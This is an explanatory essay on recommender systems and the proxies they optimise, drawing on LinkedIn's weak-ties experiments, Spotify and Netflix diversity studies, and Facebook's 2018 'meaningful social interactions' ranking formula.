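A designer who wants people to accept suggestions has good reason to use the number of mutual connections. *The invisible handshake* (Mosleh, Eckles and Rand, 2025) describes an experiment on X in which the researchers' accounts followed thousands of strangers. Some strangers could see that they shared a connection with the new follower, while for others the researchers had removed that connection. One visible mutual connection made people 35 per cent more likely to follow back. However, Mosleh warns that connecting with friends of friends often produces redundant contacts, perhaps at the expense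 of links to new communities.

### Weak ties and how to measure them

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that people hear about jobs more from acquaintances, or "weak ties", than from close friends. Close friends tend to know the same things, while acquaintances bring news from other circles.

Rajkumar and colleagues measured the strength of a tie by the number of messages two people exchanged and, separately, by their mutual connections. For the second measure they give this formula:

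tie strength = M / (Di + Dj − M − 2)

M is the number of mutual connections, and Di and Dj are each person's total number of connections. The Jaccard index of their contact lists would be M / (Di + Dj − M). Subtracting 2 from the denominator removes each person from the other's list, so for two people who are already connected, the formula is the Jaccard index of their other contacts. It therefore measures user similarity based on contacts.

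The study's most detailed results use M alone, a rougher measure of similarity. If Ana and Ben share ten connections, their tie strength is 10/988, or about 0.01, when they have 500 connections each, but 10/88, or about 0.11, when they have 50 each. In *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Rajkumar (2022) reported that weaker ties also had the advantage when the team used the relative number of mutual connections.

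### Using the tests as an experiment

LinkedIn ran the tests to improve its algorithm, and Rajkumar and colleagues analysed them afterwards. The 2015 wave covered over 4 million people, almost all in the United States, who formed more than 19 million new ties. The 2019 wave covered over 16 million people around the world. They formed about 2 billion ties and made more than 70 million job applications, which led to 600,000 new jobs.

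Comparing people who have many weak ties with people who have few would not isolate the ties' effect, because ambitious people may both seek out distant contacts and change jobs more often. The researchers also could not assign contacts, because members decide whom to invite. But LinkedIn had randomly assigned members to versions of the algorithm, and some versions led people to add more weak ties than others. Researchers call a random assignment an instrument if it influences the thing under study and affects the outcome only through it.

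For example, suppose new contacts have an average of 12 mutual connections with the member under one version and 22 under another. Under the first version, 3 in every 1,000 new contacts lead to a job, compared with 2 in every 1,000 under the second. Random assignment should make ambition and seniority about equal in the two groups of members, so the extra job per 1,000 contacts must come from the difference in suggestions. Dividing it by the difference of ten mutual connections gives a loss of 0.1 jobs per 1,000 contacts for each additional mutual connection. With several versions that shift the mix in different ways, researchers can estimate a curve instead of a single slope.

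The method works only if changing the suggestions changes whom people invite. Friedberg and colleagues estimate that moving a candidate up one place raises the chance of an invitation by 3.8 to 6.3 percentage points, even when the match is no better. Without a correction, the model that predicts invitations can overestimate how likely people are to invite the kinds of candidates that earlier versions put near the top, which creates a feedback loop.

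### An inverted U

Rajkumar and colleagues count a "job transmission" when a member joins a company where a contact has worked for at least a year, provided the two have been connected for at least a year. The table shows how the chance of a job transmission varied with the closeness of a new contact in the 2015 wave.

| Measure of closeness | Plain correlation | Estimate from random assignment |
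|---|---|---|
| Mutual connections | Closer contacts lead to more jobs | The chance rises up to about ten mutual connections, then falls |
| Messages exchanged | Closer contacts lead to more jobs | The chance is highest for the least interactive contacts and lowest for the most interactive |

The chance that any one new contact leads to a job is a fraction of 1 per cent, but the relative differences between contacts are large. Wang and Uzzi (2022), in the commentary *Weak ties, failed tries, and success*, report that a contact with ten mutual connections is almost twice as likely to lead to a job change as a contact with one. A contact with one mutual connection is more useful than a contact with 25 or more. For members with 500 connections each, a peak at ten mutual connections corresponds to a similarity of about 0.01, so the most useful new contacts shared very few of the member's connections.

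The result for messages is directly relevant to LinkedIn's ranking because one of its four models predicts how much two people will interact once connected. If that model works as intended, it gives a higher rank to people who are likely to exchange many messages with the member. Such contacts led to the fewest jobs. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on mutual connections, because the researchers could count mutual connections before a tie formed but could count messages only afterwards, when other events might already have affected how many were sent.

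### Why past data would have endorsed the proxy

Before these experiments, the largest studies had suggested that Granovetter was wrong about which individual contacts help most. Gee, Jones and Burke, in *Social Networks and Labor Markets*, used data from 6 million Facebook users and found evidence that strong ties were more valuable. Rajkumar and colleagues found the same on LinkedIn when they ignored the random assignment, but when they used it, they found that weaker ties were more valuable. A difference between Facebook and LinkedIn therefore can't explain the disagreement.

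*Which Connections Really Help You Find a Job?* (Bojinov, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions that a person's seniority and a company's rapid growth could distort the correlation. Suppose Ana's colleagues leave one after another for a growing firm nearby. She soon has dozens of mutual connections with people at that firm, and she is likely to join it herself whether or not she connects with any particular employee on LinkedIn. If she adds someone with 30 mutual connections and joins the firm two years later, the records will show a strong tie followed by a job, even if the tie made no difference.

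So a LinkedIn designer who wanted to help people find work could have checked mutual connections against years of records and concluded that they were an excellent guide. More data of the same kind would only have made the designer more confident. The correlation had the wrong sign even among ordinary contacts with 10 to 30 mutual connections, whereas in the earlier invented example of a curved relationship it was correct for the range it described.

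Friedberg and colleagues found another such reversal in the same feature. In a plain regression, members seemed to send more invitations when more of the candidates they saw were in low positions, probably because people who scroll far down see more low-ranked candidates and are also keener to make contacts. Using random assignment, the researchers found that moving a candidate into the top four raised the chance of an invitation by about 14.5 percentage points.

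### Why contacts in the middle help most

A contact has to know about jobs the member doesn't and be willing to help. Rajkumar describes this as a trade-off between novel information and closeness. Wang and Uzzi add that people are more inclined to help someone they share something with, even something as trivial as a birthday. A stranger with one mutual connection may know of a suitable vacancy but have no reason to recommend Ana for it. Somebody from her own team would recommend her, but probably only for jobs she has already heard about, just as she learned little from the near-copies in a similarity-first feed.

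Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, suggest a different explanation, that people may need to hear about an employer from more than one source before they trust it enough to apply. If Ana needs two sources, a contact who knows none of her other contacts can't persuade her alone. A contact who shares a few connections with her might also tell one of them, who then tells Ana. If the contact knows everyone she knows, the news would probably have reached her anyway.

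To test this, they simulated behaviours that spread only when a large enough share of a person's contacts have adopted them. They used real networks from the AddHealth dataset and a set of villages, as well as artificial networks. Ties of medium strength contributed most to the spread in all three cases, as on LinkedIn. This shows that a need for several sources can produce an inverted U, but so can the simpler trade-off between information and willingness to help. The simulated behaviours also spread across a whole network, whereas a job vacancy usually goes to one person. A better test would check whether members who connect with very distant contacts fail to apply for jobs at those contacts' firms, or apply but get no help.

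### How far the result reaches

The detailed curves come from the 2015 wave, because a job transmission takes at least a year to observe and the 2019 wave was too recent. An analysis of each member's total job transmissions also put medium ties ahead, but was too imprecise to distinguish them reliably from weak and strong ties. For the 2019 wave, the researchers could examine only job applications over three months. Weak ties led to more applications overall, and their advantage was clearest in industries that use a lot of software or suit remote work. Strong ties led to more applications in industries that rely less on software and robots.

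In MIT News' *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment*, co-author Sinan Aral suggests that digital industries change so quickly that people need a wide range of contacts to keep up, but says researchers still need to find out why industries differ. A system that suggested weak ties to everyone could therefore serve some members badly. It might also affect men and women differently. Wang and Uzzi cite a study of graduates' first jobs in which the advantage of weak ties appeared only for men, and women seemed to need both weak ties and strong ties to other women. Rajkumar and colleagues had no demographic data to check this.

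Another weakness is that LinkedIn randomised which version of the algorithm members saw, not their individual contacts. A version that suggested people with fewer mutual connections might also have suggested more people at large firms, which hire more. An effect of firm size would then look like an effect of mutual connections. Friedberg and colleagues, who include Rajkumar, acknowledge that analysing contacts one at a time has a related problem, because the version a member sees can also change how many contacts there are to analyse.

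Moving to a contact's company is also only one part of welfare. The measure doesn't show whether the new job paid better or the member liked it. Close contacts may also help in ways it doesn't capture. Wang and Uzzi mention research suggesting that strong ties support people through repeated rejections.

A gain for one member is also not necessarily a gain for members as a whole. If a weak tie helps Ana get a job that Ben would otherwise have got, her new job counts as a success in the experiment, but the number of people in work stays the same. Rajkumar and colleagues checked whether members affected one another through visible activity, invitations and the pool of available suggestions, but these checks don't cover competition for the same vacancy.

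### When distant contacts help everyone

*Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2025) models a case in which better contacts raise the total number of people who find work. Each person needs one opportunity, such as a job or a contract. Members of a privileged group receive more opportunities from outside the network than members of an unprivileged group. Anyone who receives more than one keeps one and passes the rest to randomly chosen contacts. An opportunity goes to waste if it reaches someone who already has one.

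Suppose a privileged person has a 20 per cent chance of ending up with no opportunity, and an unprivileged person has a 70 per cent chance. A privileged contact has a 10 per cent chance of passing on an opportunity, and an unprivileged contact has a 3 per cent chance. Each new tie reduces each person's welfare by 1 per cent of the value of an opportunity.

| New tie | Gain to first person | Gain to second person | Total gain before costs |
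|---|---|---|---|
| Two privileged people | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A privileged and an unprivileged person | 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.076 |

The mixed tie is worth almost twice as much in total, but the privileged person would refuse it because it costs 0.01 and brings them only 0.006. Two privileged people would connect. The groups can therefore separate even though nobody in the model prefers their own kind. (The example ignores one part of the model, which is that people with more contacts spread their spare opportunities more thinly.)

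In the model, a recommendation removes the effort of connecting, so the privileged person would accept a tie with someone in the other group if the platform suggested it. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when the initial inequality is large enough, recommending ties between the groups produces more total welfare than recommending none or a smaller share of them. A platform that makes no recommendations increases inequality. These results don't depend on distant contacts having different information, since all opportunities in the model are identical. But the model defines similarity as having similar prospects, which may not match the number of mutual connections. Real platforms can also reduce the effort of connecting without removing it.

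### How suggestions change the network

Accepting suggestions also changes how many mutual connections people have. If Ana connects with one more person from a tight circle, she gains a mutual connection with everyone else in it, and they all become stronger candidates for her next list. In the simulations of *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025), recommendations made networks denser and more clustered, and the differences were about twice as large late in a run as early on. In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), an audit of Twitter's friend recommender, test accounts that followed the recommender's suggestions ended up in denser networks with more mutual following than test accounts that relied on social endorsement.

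*Social Media and Digital Collaboration*, however, reports a large randomised experiment on the video platform Kwai in which friend suggestions made people's networks larger and more diverse as well as denser. None of these three studies measured whether the new contacts were useful.

### What LinkedIn did with the finding

A New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald in 2022 reported that LinkedIn had used the findings in several features, including a tool that notifies members when a connection, or a connection's connection, is hiring. The study had not led LinkedIn to change People You May Know. The article quoted critics who objected that members did not know about tests that could affect their careers. LinkedIn replied that it had acted consistently with its user agreement, and Rajkumar said that nobody had been put at a disadvantage.

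Simply putting weak ties first might not have helped members much, since people are less likely to connect with someone they share no contacts with. To rank suggestions by their value for finding a job, LinkedIn would need to multiply the chance that two people connect by the chance that the connection then leads to a job. Suppose a suggested contact with 30 mutual connections has a 30 per cent chance of connecting with the member, and that connection would have a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to a job. For a contact with ten mutual connections, the chances are 20 and 0.2 per cent. The first suggestion has a 0.03 per cent chance overall of leading to a job and the second 0.04 per cent, so the second should rank higher even though the member is less likely to act on it. LinkedIn already predicts the chance that two people connect. The chance that a connection leads to a job is harder to learn,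 because each job takes a year or more to show up and, as the experiments demonstrated, past records can be misleading.

VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm* describes a change to LinkedIn's ranking that gives infrequent users equal representation among the suggestions. Infrequent users received 5.44 per cent more invitations and made 4.8 per cent more connections, with little effect on frequent users. This suggests that a platform can pursue a second goal without losing much engagement, though the figures don't measure anyone's chances of finding work.

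A system that recommends jobs directly can optimise for something closer to what members want. According to *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), LinkedIn decides whom to notify about a new job by predicting whether a member will apply and how much attention recruiters will give the application. Similarity between users can also work well for this task. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith describes building a collaborative-filtering recommender for a job site, which compared users by an approximate Jaccard index of the jobs they had viewed. It became so popular that it drew traffic away from the site's paid search page. Griffith attributes its popularity to incentives, because the employers who paid for the site wanted good matches as much as the job seekers did, but he doesn't report how many users were hired.

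## Personalised podcasts on Spotify and films on Netflix

A job site can check whether its users found work, but a music or film service has no comparable outcome and mostly has data on what people play. Researchers often also measure how varied people's choices are, because a narrowing range might mean that a recommender is serving them badly. Large experiments on Spotify and Netflix suggest that such narrowing is hard to interpret.

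### Podcasts chosen from music history

In spring 2019 Spotify ran a two-week test of two ways to recommend podcasts, both aimed solely at increasing podcast listening. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results for 852,937 paying users in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played or followed a podcast on the service. They all saw a row of ten suggestions, "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home page. For about half of them, the row held the podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country. For the rest, a neural network used their music history and demographic details to predict which podcasts they would follow. The lists stayed fixed throughout the test, and the row disappeared once a user had played or followed any podcast.

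Personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 28.90 per cent. The share of users who played at least one podcast rose from 4.8 to about 6.5 per cent, and Holtz and colleagues estimate that these extra listeners account for the whole increase. People who would have tried a podcast with or without personalisation played slightly fewer with it.

To measure how varied each person's listening was, the researchers used the 13 categories that Spotify had for podcasts, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated the Shannon entropy:

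entropy = −(sum of s × ln s)

Here s is the share of a person's listening in each category. Entropy is zero for someone who listens to a single category and about 0.69 for someone who divides their time equally between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51 per cent lower with personalised suggestions. Some of that difference could come from new listeners drawn in by personalisation, who may have had narrower habits anyway. For people who would have listened under either version, the estimated fall was 11.29 per cent. This estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between these people and the new listeners.

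The fall is also hard to interpret because people listened to so little. People who were shown the popularity list and tried podcasts averaged about 1.6 streams over the fortnight. With so few streams, entropy depends heavily on how many category tags a podcast's makers gave it. A listener who plays one episode of a podcast with four tags has an entropy of 1.39, while one who plays episodes of two different podcasts tagged only as true crime has an entropy of zero. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer tags.

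### Narrower listeners, more varied listening

Each listener's choices became narrower, but diversity across listeners rose by 5.96 per cent. This measure uses cosine similarity to compare each person's mix of categories with the average mix, and it rises as people move away from the average.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose the popularity list leads Ana and Ben to divide their time equally between comedy and news, and personalised lists then give Ana only comedy and Ben only news.

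| | Ana | Ben | Entropy for each | Cosine with the average mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity list | Half comedy, half news | Half comedy, half news | 0.69 | 1 |
| Personalised lists | Comedy | News | 0 | 0.71 |

The total amounts of comedy and news stay the same, but the variety that used to be within each person's listening is now between the two people.

A recommender can also have the opposite effect, making each person's consumption more varied and the group's less so. Holtz and colleagues give the example of four people who each consume a different item until a recommender leads them all to consume the same two. They contrast their own result with an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or higher and lowered aggregate diversity. The effect can also depend on the type of content. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations,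 following recommendations more often made individuals' listening on Last.fm clearly more varied but had only a mild effect on the variety of Amazon purchases.

Spotify's personalised lists also spread listening over more podcasts. Among the 1,000 most popular podcasts, the Gini coefficient of streams fell from 0.692 to 0.642. The coefficient is 0 when every podcast gets the same number of streams and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of them.

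Personalisation made Spotify's users less alike, whereas most recommenders in the simulated communities made users more alike. These findings are compatible because Spotify compared personalisation with lists that were the same for everyone in a demographic group, and neither version allowed a feedback loop. A comedy fan and a news fan don't necessarily lose anything by hearing different podcasts, although Holtz and colleagues give the Spotify pattern the harmful-sounding name "Balkanization". They state in a footnote that they did not consider whether the recommendations raised or lowered users' welfare.

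### Listening outside the recommendations

The test changed only one row on the home page, yet it also affected what people played from other parts of the app, such as search and their own library.

| | Home page | Elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +55.75% | +10.47% |
| Average entropy of people who listened there | −17.70% | −3.31% |
| Diversity across listeners | +14.04% | No detectable change |

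Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may influence what people look for on their own. A simpler possibility is that people discover a podcast on the home page, follow it, and play the next episode from their library, which counts as listening elsewhere even though the recommendation led them to it.

The effects shrank quickly after the test ended, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that a company can change course if personalisation turns out to have undesirable effects. However, Spotify withdrew the row for only a few weeks, then gave everyone the personalised version in late May. The follow-up can therefore show that two weeks of personalised suggestions had little lasting effect, but not what years of them would do.

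### Do people with varied tastes stay because of the variety?

Holtz and colleagues worry about lower individual diversity partly because of an earlier finding about music. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied the listening of more than 100 million subscribers over four weeks. They used an embedding in which songs are close together if they tend to appear in the same playlists. Each listener's score is the average cosine similarity between the songs they played and the centre of those songs. "Specialists", whose songs lie close together, score high, and "generalists" score low. Unlike entropy, this measure reflects that a funk track and a Gregorian chant are further apart than two Beatles songs.

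Generalists were much more likely than specialists to stay. Among the least active subscribers, the share of specialists who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, compared with 5 points for generalists. Generalists on the free version were also more likely to start paying. Among the most active free users, the share who did so was 35 points higher for generalists than for specialists.

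Almost everyone listened to less diverse music when they let playlists or radio choose the songs than when they chose for themselves. People whose listening became more diverse over a year tended to shift away from playlists and radio.

The evidence that algorithms narrow people's listening, and that narrower listening drives them away, is correlational. Anderson and colleagues point out that an engaged music lover may both explore widely and keep a subscription, in which case adding variety to a casual listener's playlist wouldn't make that person stay. People may also turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. The recommendations would then be narrow because people use them to find similar music. A person's diversity score in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.56 with their score a year later, which fits the idea that the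 score largely reflects a lasting trait.

A randomised experiment on LinkedIn reversed a conclusion that years of records had supported, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on musical diversity. It would need to vary how diverse people's music is while keeping it equally well suited to them, then track who leaves. Anderson and colleagues note that this would be hard because a diverse playlist can be anything from carefully selected to random. Even a clear result would be about retention, which is a proxy for welfare.

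They did run a smaller randomised test on 540,000 users of the free version who played Spotify's playlists of songs from particular decades. One version ranked songs by popularity, and another by how close they were to the user's taste in the embedding. In the short run, ranking by similarity increased the number of songs played by about 26 per cent for specialists and 10 per cent for generalists, who have broader tastes. Skips also rose, by about 3 and 5 per cent respectively.

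### What happens when a recommender gets better

The podcast test compared personalised recommendations with popularity-based ones. Netflix already personalises its home page, so an experiment there could measure the effect of improving an established system. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was on the first day, while the other received every update Netflix released. The updates included changes to the models and to the weight they gave plays and thumbs-up ratings. None was designed to promote less popular titles.

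The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of plays and adding the results. This index is 0.25 if four titles each get a quarter of the plays, and 1 if one title gets them all.

| Measure | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Different titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
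| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs-up | +0.57% |

Viewing shifted from the most popular 5 per cent of titles mostly to other titles in the top half of the popularity ranking, and the bottom half hardly gained.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender shows people a hit when it can't identify what they would like best. Suppose that out of 100 viewers, 60 would most enjoy a hit, 30 a moderately popular drama and 10 an obscure documentary. The recommender recognises half of the drama's fans and a tenth of the documentary's, and shows everyone else the hit. So 84 people see the hit, 15 the drama and one the documentary. If an update raises the two recognition rates to 70 and 20 per cent, the numbers become 77, 21 and two. Recommendations are less concentrated, and seven more people see the title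 that suits them best. The drama gains most because it has enough viewers for the recommender to learn from, and many of its fans had not yet been recognised.

On this account, some of the hit's earlier audience watched it only because the recommender had not offered them anything better, and others who saw it recommended watched nothing. If Netflix had made its recommendations more diverse simply by replacing hits with titles nobody wanted, subscribers would have searched for the hits or watched less. Instead, they watched more and relied on recommendations more often.

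The evidence that people found more titles they liked is fairly strong, but it is less clear that the average title suited them better. The share of plays that lasted at least 30 minutes and the share that earned a thumbs-up both fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suspect that extra titles, which people would otherwise not have watched, pulled down the average. If a viewer used to like eight titles out of ten and now likes nine out of twelve, the share drops from 80 to 75 per cent even though the viewer has found another good title. When the researchers tried to remove the effect of these extra plays, they couldn't tell whether the remaining matches had improved or worsened.

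The Netflix experiment has other limits as a response to Spotify's. It counted titles but not genres, so subscribers could have played more titles from fewer genres. Thumbs ratings and completed titles are closer to user utility than hours watched, but they are still recorded behaviour. The researchers also all worked for Netflix.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effects of simpler recommenders. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12 per cent and raise the concentration of viewing by 42.5 per cent. A basic version of matrix factorisation would reduce engagement by 4 per cent and raise concentration by 37.5 per cent. Random recommendations would reduce engagement the most, by 16 per cent, and lower concentration by only 2.5 per cent. If these estimates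 are right, an algorithm that relies on similar behaviour can concentrate viewing far more than one that personalises better, and random variety adds little that people watch. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to draw precise conclusions about users' welfare.

News can follow the same pattern as Netflix. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a test at the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten in which personalised recommendations led people to read a wider variety of articles, rely less on popular ones and spend more time reading.

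### Asking readers whether they were satisfied

Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, in *More of the Same?* (2025), asked people about feeds with more or less similar content. They measured similarity between an article and those a reader had already saved, not between users. Participants chose at least five articles from a news feed and came back 48 hours later to a new one. Articles that scored as familiar made up 70 per cent of the new feed for one group and 30 per cent for the other. The score combined text similarity with a bonus for recent publication.

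Among the 166 people who completed both sessions, average satisfaction was 4.15 out of 5 with the high-similarity feed and 4.34 with the low-similarity one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with the high-similarity feed being anywhere from about 0.45 points worse to 0.07 points better, so a large benefit from similarity looks unlikely. But people rated their satisfaction with the articles they had chosen, and a reader can find a few good articles in a feed that is mostly unsuitable.

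Clicks fell less with the similar feed (from 5.85 to 5.51 per person) than with the dissimilar one (from 5.75 to 4.06). Kasangu and colleagues report the difference between these declines as not significant, although its p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A publisher who looked only at clicks would have some reason to choose the similar feed, but the satisfaction scores give no reason to prefer it. TikTok users in *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) rated the content of their sessions slightly higher when it differed from what they had watched before, though this is only an association.

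### When narrower consumption is a loss

The same fall in diversity can help one person and harm another. Suppose Ana and Ben each listen to ten podcasts. Ana gets 10 points of enjoyment from her first comedy and 6 from her first news programme. Ben gets 8 from his first podcast of each kind. For both, each further podcast of the same kind is worth one point less than the last.

| | Five comedy, five news | Seven comedy, three news |
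|---|---|---|
| Ana's enjoyment | 60 | 64 |
| Ben's enjoyment | 60 | 56 |

The entropy of Ana's and Ben's listening falls by 12 per cent each, about as much as in Spotify's test. The narrower mix suits Ana better, because the equal split gave her news she didn't much want. Ben is worse off, because he likes news and comedy equally and gets tired of comedy.

Ana can also end up with too much comedy. Ten comedies would give her only 55 points, less than the equal split. But a recommender that scored every podcast as if it were her first would fill all ten places with comedy, because each comedy would score 10 and each news programme 6. It would correctly predict the value of each podcast on its own, but ignore how much that value depends on the other podcasts.

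Narrowing can also prevent people from developing new tastes. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) describes a model in which enjoyment of a style grows with exposure, then declines as it becomes stale. A new genre does badly in a short test because listeners haven't yet learned to like it, so the platform stops recommending it. The platform's forecasts can then be very accurate, because nobody hears enough of the genre to start liking it. In this model, moderately noisy recommendations leave listeners better off than precise ones because the errors expose them to unfamiliar music, but too much noise does harm.

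Some platforms have found signs of such missed interests. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a change on the video app Kuaishou to recover interests that biased training had suppressed. People engaged with a wider range of content, and the number of daily users rose by 0.069 per cent. *PinEqualizer* (2026) compared removing fresh content from Pinterest with removing the same amount of content at random. It found that the later gains in retention from showing fresh content were larger than the short-term losses.

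Such gains can take a long time to appear. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to produce half its eventual effect on daily use. Retention is even harder to measure on subscription services, where people may decide whether to renew only every 30 days.

Spotify's two-week test was too short to detect a loss of this kind. The people who tried a podcast only because the suggestions were personal probably found something that suited them better than the popular list did. There is less reason to think the suggestions were a better match for people who would have listened anyway, because their listening became narrower and they played slightly less. To find out whether these listeners were more like Ana or Ben, Spotify would have had to ask what they thought of the podcasts, or offer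 them the missing categories later and see whether they wanted them.

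## Facebook's attempt to measure meaningful interaction

Facebook asked its users what they valued before it changed the ranking of its main feed in January 2018. The company wanted a better proxy than the ones it had, and called the new one "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), the head of the feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Posts from friends and family would rank higher, as would posts likely to start a conversation, such as a friend's request for advice. Publishers would lose some of their reach, and Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

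Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos was less good for people than interacting with each other. He expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, describes a second motive that the company publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

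The new metric was therefore still a form of engagement. It counted recorded behaviour, but gave some kinds much more weight than others.

### How the formula worked

The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Metz gives the points used at launch in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
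| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted text as significant if it had at least about five different words, and a message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different figures for event replies.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, using 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

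These points measured interactions that had already happened. To rank posts, Facebook had to predict them. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute reconstructs the ranking formula from the documents, roughly as follows:

score = closeness × sum of (chance of each action × its points)

Suppose a friend of Ana's posts a holiday photo. Ana has a 20 per cent chance of liking it and a 2 per cent chance of commenting, so the photo scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.8. A stranger posts an attack on a politician, and Ana has a 5 per cent chance of liking it, a 4 per cent chance of leaving an angry reaction and a 5 per cent chance of commenting. That post scores 1.75, but the multiplier for strangers reduces its score to about 0.53, so the photo ranks higher.

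Now suppose the friend reshares the attack. If the formula counts Ana's response as an interaction between friends, the post keeps its full 1.75 and ranks well above the photo, even though Ana is more likely to respond to the photo.

Narayanan points out that a system built only to predict engagement would not need the closeness multiplier, because it could learn from behaviour how much each user prefers posts from friends. He thinks Facebook added the multiplier to favour friends and family even if that reduced short-term engagement somewhat, hoping to increase long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm couldn't measure.

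### Whose value the points measured

The team had little more than a month to set the points. According to Metz, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than the type of response. The company also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few more likes or comments than others, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write.

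*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes an internal document confirming that the basic points came from experiments measuring "value to the originator/producer" of a post, which differs from its value to the person reading the feed. A comment from Ana may delight the friend who posted the photo, but Ana isn't necessarily better off with a feed full of posts she would comment on.

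The survey did not support every weight Facebook assigned. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the resharer and the resharer's friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with enough text as many points as a comment. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the survey looked limited, since the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

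Shortly before the launch, one employee asked colleagues whether giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. They answered that it might, but that the company was working hard not to promote engagement bait.

### What followed inside the company

The metric did well by its own standard. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 research note described by Metz, people spent more time looking at their feeds. One memo found that users considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and that they were also more trustworthy.

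But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed article called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". Facebook users shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of which attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

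BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, because its traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. In November, a Facebook researcher nevertheless found some support for Peretti's account. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and after checking 13 other popular publishers and sites, the researcher concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed.

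Political parties adapted too. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had pushed its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but these got the most engagement and "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

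### How strong the internal evidence is

The parties' accounts are self-reported, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices. The finding about clicks is a correlation, and a provocative article might attract both clicks and hostile comments under any ranking.

Facebook's tests of one part of the algorithm, which staff called "downstream" interactions, are better evidence. This part raised a post in a user's feed if the algorithm predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. When Facebook reduced the influence of this part on posts about civic matters and health, false content spread less. The company introduced the change for both categories in spring 2020.

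The claim that Facebook as a whole became angrier is harder to establish. It is in the Journal's headline, and Hagey and Horwitz attribute it to staff warnings, but they cite no measurement of anger across the site before and after the change. They do cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43 per cent over 15 months. However, that period began before the new ranking, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017.

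A memo also doesn't necessarily represent the company's view. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that good ranking encourages people to add friends they don't care about, because they will rarely see those friends' posts. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

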